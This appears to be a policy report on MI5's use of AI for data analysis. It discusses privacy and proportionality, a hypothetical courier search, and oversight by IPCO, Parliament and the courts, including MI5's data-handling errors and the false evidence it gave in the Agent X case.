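The argument for using software is that people see less of the data. If MI5 has 10,000 messages to search and software picks out 200, nobody reads the other 9,800. Better targeting could also keep more innocent people out of investigations. A government lawyer told Janjeva and colleagues that selection by machine does invade privacy, but thought it important that the intrusion is not at first "apparent to human consciousness".

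In 2020 the Court of Appeal gave this view some support in a case about South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. It considered the effect on each passer-by who did not match the watch list negligible, and did not accept that scanning many people gave that effect more weight.

Critics reply that the intrusion lies in collecting, storing and processing the data, whether people or software do it. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that keeping personal data can interfere with privacy even if nobody looks at it. Software also lets an agency analyse far more. If MI5 staff would have had time to read only 500 of those 10,000 messages, the software has examined 9,500 that nobody would have read. It can also combine scattered records into a profile of someone's habits and contacts, and its mistakes may affect some groups more than others. Anderson's review records that MI5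 saw "additional promise" in machine learning and predictive analytics for bulk datasets as early as 2015, although the uses his team examined for an earlier review in 2016 looked fairly simple.

Both sides accept that an agency interferes with privacy to some extent as soon as it obtains data. The government conceded this in a 2019 case brought by Liberty, arguing only that the intrusion was not "meaningful" until someone selected the data for examination. Liberty called that position "dangerous and artificial". The remaining dispute is about the degree of intrusion, which depends largely on what MI5 would have done without the software. Software probably reduces the intrusion if people would otherwise have read everything, but if it examines material that nobody had time to read, it probably adds some intrusion that the results have to justify. McCallum's description of "an avalanche of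 information" suggests that MI5 is often in the second situation.

Babuta and colleagues concluded that nobody should assume automated analysis is less intrusive than human analysis, and Janjeva and colleagues left the question open. Both groups also worried that several systems feeding into one another might be disproportionate in combination, even if each looked proportionate by itself.

### Six factors applied to one search

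To make such judgements more consistent, Janjeva and colleagues drew up questions under six headings: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources. They based them partly on interviews and focus groups with 14 people, mostly from government and law enforcement. The Turing's defence and security programme, to which MI5 belongs, supported the study, so it is not an outsider's view of national security. That probably made the questions more practical, but the researchers acknowledged that they had heard less from academics and others without experience of the work.

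In a hypothetical case, MI5 learns that an unidentified courier for a hostile state will fly to Britain within ten days. It has a bulk dataset of two million travel bookings and software that ranks them by how closely they resemble the past journeys of 40 known couriers. The software flags 300 bookings.

The first heading, datasets, covers the data used for training and testing as well as the data MI5 wants to search. Forty couriers are not many to learn from, and if most came from one country, the software may just flag travellers of that nationality. MI5 should also ask whether it could search less data. If the tip names a likely route, only 60,000 bookings might be relevant, and at the same rate the software would flag nine people instead of 300. The narrower search is much less intrusive, but it will miss the courier if the tip is wrong about the route.

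How intrusive the results are depends greatly on what happens to the people flagged. If the software automatically requested phone records for all 300, at least 299 of whom are presumably innocent, that would be far more intrusive than an analyst checking the list against other intelligence. Human inspection has to be feasible as well as required. At ten minutes each, checking 300 bookings would take 50 hours, while nine would take an hour and a half. Analysts would also need to see which journeys led to each match, or they could do little except trust the ranking.

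Under tool design, MI5 would ask whether the software is established or a prototype, whether analysts can adjust its threshold, and when it will need retraining. Data management covers who can see the list and when MI5 deletes the names of people it has ruled out. The retention policy should cover both training data and results, though MI5 may have reason to keep the training data longer, for instance to retrain the model.

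The ten-day deadline comes under timelines and resources. Urgency can justify accepting more errors, so a search that is reasonable this week might not be reasonable as a routine monthly check. The framework does not produce a score. In this case it would probably support starting with the named route and widening the search only if that failed, as would the third step of the legal test.

### The Technology Advisory Panel's assessment aid

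In April 2025 the Technology Advisory Panel, the expert group that advises the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, published the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid*, a framework that builds on this work. It arranges its questions by the stages of a model's life: concept, development, operation, and exploitation of the results. Muffy Calder, who co-wrote the 2023 study, chaired the panel when that study came out.

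Some of the questions go further than the earlier ones. At the concept stage, developers have to explain why they need AI at all, and why the past should be a good guide to future behaviour. The courier software's developers might find the first question hard to answer, because a simple rule based on the route and dates might work as well and be easier to explain. The second might also be hard, because a hostile state can change its couriers' habits once it learns that some of them are known. The panel also asks what assurances there are about data and models from outside suppliers, whether fine-tuning could leak data back to a supplier, and whether one model's results go straight into another without a person checking them. The last question would matter if MI5 retrained the courier software on the software's own unchecked matches.

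The aid is not law, and MI5's page on analysis does not mention it. According to IPCO, the panel makes no decisions, its advice cannot constrain the Judicial Commissioners, and the aid does not represent IPCO's policy. IPCO also said in its spring 2025 newsletter that the aid does not replace the legal test of proportionality.

The aid is mainly for judging whether a model suits a task, while the law also requires the task to justify the intrusion. MI5 would be acting unlawfully if it used a well-tested model with excellent data management to monitor peaceful critics of the government for no permitted purpose. Using even a rough prototype for a few hours might be proportionate if it offered the best chance of finding a bomb.

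## How the commitments are checked, and MI5's record of keeping them

Three bodies outside MI5 can check whether it uses AI as it has promised: IPCO, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints against the intelligence agencies. All three can examine secret material, but they look at different things and at different times.

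### What each body sees

IPCO is closest to MI5's daily work. Its judges approve or refuse warrants in advance, and its inspectors later visit to examine the records. According to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), IPCO oversees about 600 public authorities and carried out 393 inspections in 2024, 36 of them at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Members of the Technology Advisory Panel joined inspections at MI5, both to advise on technology and to learn how the agency works. They are best placed to ask MI5 for a model's error rates and to understand the answer.

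The judges seldom refuse applications. In 2024 they considered 159 warrants for bulk personal datasets from all the agencies and refused one. In a notice about the previous year's report, *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025), IPCO took the low number of refusals as a sign of careful applications and rigorous judges. This explanation has some merit, because a judge with doubts can ask for more information before deciding. The judges did so 93 times in 2024 across all powers and authorities, and in most of those cases the applicant supplied enough detail or revised the application.

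IPCO can inspect only what the agencies show it. In 2023 the then Foreign Secretary refused to give the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, certain documents, the first time any public authority had done so. Leveson challenged the decision and received them in September 2024. MI5 was not responsible for the refusal, but the case shows that even a commissioner who challenges a refusal may wait months for documents.

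The ISC, a committee of MPs and peers, oversees seven organisations, including MI5. It can look at their policies, administration and spending, and some operations. It could therefore ask whether MI5's AI is worth the money, or what the Turing partnership has produced, which are not really questions for IPCO. Between July 2023 and March 2025 it also worked on an inquiry into cloud technologies, which may cover the systems McCallum mentioned in 2024. In a press notice about its latest annual report, the ISC (2025) complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its governance, resourcing and remit, though it welcomed the first signs of action.

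The Investigatory Powers Tribunal normally acts only when somebody complains, which is a problem with AI. If software wrongly flags someone's holiday photograph and an analyst then looks through their other pictures, that person will probably never find out. IPCO has to tell people about an error only if it caused them significant harm or prejudice and telling them is in the public interest. It found no such error by any authority in 2024. Campaign groups can bring cases without knowing exactly whose data an agency mishandled, but they still need some public sign that something went wrong.

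An intelligence agency must normally report a serious personal data breach to the Information Commissioner, but not if the breach is also an error under the Investigatory Powers Act. IPCO pointed out that it has no power to enforce data protection law, so the Information Commissioner, who does, may never hear of the breach. Outsiders cannot easily check for such breaches, because the 2024 amendments gave material from IPCO an absolute exemption from freedom of information requests. Leveson said he still meant to be as open as national security allowed.

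### IPCO's work on AI

IPCO drew up a "Scope of Interest in AI" in 2024 and published it in March 2025. It mainly wants to know whether AI lets authorities investigate more people, and how it changes the intrusion on those people and on bystanders (IPCO, 2025). The scope covers tools that help staff apply for covert powers, carry out the authorised activity, analyse the resulting data, or decide what to keep, share and delete. IPCO's criteria for AI include working autonomously, adapting to new information, and generating outputs such as text or predictions. AI features in ordinary office software can also count.

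Software that searches messages MI5 intercepted under a warrant clearly falls within this scope. Sorting photographs from a suspect's phone, MI5's usual example, is less clear. If MI5 got the photographs by hacking the phone, IPCO oversees the power it used. If the police seized the phone after an arrest, they were not using a covert power, so the sorting may be outside IPCO's remit even though the software is the same. Research at the Turing on public or invented data would probably also be outside it, at least until MI5 used the results on material it had collected covertly.

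Inspectors now use the framework to identify which uses of AI they should oversee. This oversight is at an early stage. IPCO described the scope as a basis for "information gathering discussions", and the AI chapter of its 2024 report contains no findings about MI5 or any other authority and no count of the AI tools inspectors came across.

The lack of findings is mildly reassuring. In previous years Leveson had sent the Prime Minister a separate letter about sensitive details, but he wrote that he had not needed one for 2024 because the report covered everything. A secret finding of serious AI misuse that year is therefore unlikely. But inspectors have only just agreed on what counts as AI, so they may not have examined much of it. IPCO promised an update in its report for 2025, but as of August 2026 the latest report listed on its *Annual Reports* page was the one for 2024, published in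 December 2025.

The government's draft code for Part 7A, the lighter regime for less private datasets, suggested that using data to build and test machine learning models could be relevant to how much expectation of privacy people have in it. IPCO agreed, but added that this use might raise the expectation of privacy rather than lower it, depending on the model's purpose. For example, few people would mind if MI5 used public street photographs to train software to read road signs, but many would mind if it used them to train software to guess the religion of passers-by. IPCO also looked at some of the agencies' draft categories of dataset before the regime began, and raised concerns about how the agencies had defined them.

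Datasets that stay with another organisation will be harder to check. An agency may not know exactly what such a dataset contains. IPCO accepts that auditing the agency's searches may often be technically impossible, or too risky because a log on someone else's computer could reveal whom the agency is investigating. In those cases inspectors may have to rely largely on the agency's own account.

In early 2025, Leveson also chaired a panel discussion on *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing*, a study by CETaS, the Turing's security research centre. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* reported that a majority supported national security agencies handling personal data for operations, but that people were sceptical about sharing it with political parties or companies. That scepticism matters for MI5, which works with private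 companies. People who support the general idea of agencies handling personal data might also object to a particular tool if they learned how often it was wrong.

### IPCO's resources

The Home Secretary gave IPCO £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before, although its work has been growing. Applications for communications data (records of who contacted whom and when, but not the content) rose by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024. The government has also given IPCO several new duties, including oversight of the new dataset regimes, without adding money for them.

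In October 2024 IPCO cut the number of judges from 15 to 13 and the days each one works from 90 a year to 80. This reduced their total working days from 1,350 a year to 1,040, or by 23%. IPCO said the change would not affect its service for authorisations. But Leveson wrote in July 2025 that IPCO had already made all the savings it could without significantly changing how it operates, and that further cuts in later years could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

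AI makes the shortage worse because it takes longer to inspect. An inspector can check an ordinary search by reading the analyst's written reason for it, but may also need to go through the training data and test results if a trained model did the search. Leveson said in IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report* (2025) that this work demanded "greater technical expertise" at a time of constrained resources.

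### MI5's errors and the 2023 inspection

Little has been published about MI5's AI, so the best available evidence is its general record of handling data and dealing with its overseers. None of the cases below is known to have involved AI.

IPCO's overall judgement is favourable. It reported in 2025 that each agency puts significant effort into a strong culture of compliance, and that authorities report most of their errors themselves. None of the agencies' errors in 2024 indicated a systemic failure or an attempt to get around the safeguards. The number of errors MI5 reported rose sharply, but the total is misleading.

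| Year | All errors reported by MI5 | Errors with bulk personal datasets | All other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 130 | 14 | 116 |
| 2020 | 70 | 11 | 59 |
| 2021 | 71 | 11 | 60 |
| 2022 | 136 | 20 | 116 |
| 2023 | 143 | 43 | 100 |
| 2024 | 203 | 113 | 90 |

The whole increase in errors since 2022 comes from bulk personal datasets, and other errors have fallen two years running. IPCO explained that MI5 had begun to audit more strictly the reasons staff record for examining these datasets, and that most of the errors were typing mistakes in details such as a person's information or a phone number. A mistyped number could still bring up a stranger's records. MI5 found these errors because it checked more carefully, so a low number of reported errors involving AI would probably mean little until MI5 had audited the tools properly.

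MI5 also reviewed other covert cameras internally after failing to remove access to one when its authorisation ended. It found ten more cases in which a camera had kept taking still pictures for too long or staff had been slow to cancel the authorisation. MI5 reported them all, restricted access to the pictures and marked them for deletion. Like the cameras, software that scores every new image as it arrives would keep running until somebody stopped it.

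In 2023 the commissioner ordered an inspection of how MI5 identifies "protected data" when it first examines a bulk personal dataset. Protected data is, roughly, data that needs a specific warrant, so if MI5 fails to identify it, the agency may wrongly keep the dataset under a class warrant. IPCO reported that inspectors were satisfied with MI5's "robust and comprehensive procedures". This is the most encouraging published finding for AI, because MI5 has to know what is in a dataset before it can decide whether training a model on it is acceptable. However, the inspectors assessed only the procedures for sorting the data, not what MI5 did with it afterwards.

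In *MI5 and police illegally grabbed journalist's call records to find sources*, Ponsford (2026) reported in July that MI5 and the Police Service of Northern Ireland had paid £20,000 in damages to a former BBC journalist.

### The 2019 data-handling case

On 27 February 2019 the commissioner at the time, Sir Adrian Fulford, learned that MI5 had identified problems in one of its computer systems. MI5 could not be sure that it was following the legal safeguards for material in the system, including data obtained under warrants. The Home Secretary told Parliament about this on 9 May.

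Inspectors and technical experts then spent 48 days at MI5 over four inspections between March and September, and a member of the Technology Advisory Panel examined the technical side. MI5 added automatic and manual checks and changed the system so that it enforced some of the rules. According to IPCO's *Compliance inspections of MI5 complete* (2019), published on 22 October, the system was by then fit for purpose. Fulford said he was impressed by the "speed, focus and dedication" of MI5's response.

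He was praising MI5's work to fix the problem. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal later judged MI5's earlier conduct more harshly, ruling in January 2023 that it had unlawfully held some data since late 2014 and had failed to report the problem as it should have. Liberty and Privacy International had brought the case.

The two findings suggest that MI5 can fix a data problem quickly when outsiders are watching, but may leave one unfixed for years when they are not. Training AI could make such problems harder to fix, because developers often copy data into new formats and test sets, and each copy needs its own deletion date. Thorough checking also takes a lot of time, as the 48 days were spent on a single system.

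### False evidence in the Agent X case

The case that most damaged MI5's credibility began with an informant known as X, a right-wing extremist who abused two former partners. To terrorise one of them, known as Beth, he told her that he worked for MI5. In several conversations in June 2020, MI5's head of communications told a BBC journalist, Daniel De Simone, that X was an MI5 agent. When the Attorney General went to court in early 2022 to stop the BBC from naming X, a senior MI5 officer gave evidence that MI5 had kept to its usual policy of neither confirming nor denying whether someone is an agent.

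That was false. MI5 relied on the same evidence against Beth in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal and in a related High Court case, so it misled two courts in three sets of proceedings. According to the summary of the High Court's judgment in *HM Attorney General v BBC* (2025), the truth came out only because De Simone later found his notes and recordings.

MI5 also misled IPCO, and this part of the case is the most relevant to AI. IPCO inspected MI5's handling of X in 2022, and its draft report correctly recorded that MI5 had disclosed X's status. According to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, IPCO said MI5's assurances had misled it into removing that finding. Inspectors would often know less about a machine learning model to begin with, since the files may not reveal how it behaves. They would then depend even more on MI5's explanations, so it would be safer for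 them to test the software themselves.

MI5 admitted in January 2025 that the evidence was false, and McCallum apologised that year. MI5's internal inquiry and an external one it commissioned both attributed the false evidence to mistakes and found no deliberate attempt to mislead the court. In July the High Court ruled that these investigations had "serious procedural deficiencies" and that nobody could yet rely on their conclusions. It also criticised MI5 for explaining itself piecemeal and only after the court repeatedly intervened. The tribunal reached a similar decision on 30 July, and in September the Prime Minister directed IPCO to investigate.

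IPCO had itself been deceived in the episode it was investigating, which gave it a good reason to be thorough but also an interest in how its own part looked. Sir John Goldring, the deputy commissioner, led the work. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), released on 16 July, summarises his findings of "serious and systemic failures". The person who had told the BBC about X knew what he had done and did not report it. Others at MI5 also knew but let the false account persist. MI5's lawyers assumed that everyone who contributed to the witness statements understood their duty to be candid, and did not explain it to them. Leveson said that failings of candour "undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability".

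MI5 has accepted much of this. In March 2026 it settled Beth's claim for a confidential sum and admitted that its record keeping had fallen "well short" of the professional standard it expects. McCallum has started a major programme of changes, which IPCO will monitor. There is some reason to expect results, because MI5 had already changed how it manages agents after the 2022 inspection, and IPCO has tested those changes at later inspections. The government also plans to tighten oversight of MI5, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026).

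No one at MI5 will face contempt proceedings, because the High Court ruled on 3 November 2026 that they would not be in the public interest. The police can still pass evidence of an offence to prosecutors (The Straits Times, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026). McCallum repeated his apology on the day of the ruling.

In *Spies and judges*, Green found several of the court's reasons unconvincing. The court argued that a fine would take money from counter-terrorism, but other courts fine water companies that could have spent the money on preventing pollution. The judges also thought they were badly placed to test the evidence, but Green regards testing evidence as a court's job. Green accepted that the court could not simply adopt Goldring's findings, especially as some people dispute them, but doubted that any prosecution would follow. If Green is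 right, the main penalties for giving a false assurance to a court are embarrassment, internal discipline and closer inspection. An official who gave IPCO a false assurance about an AI tool would probably have even less to fear from the courts, because the statement would not normally be evidence in a case.
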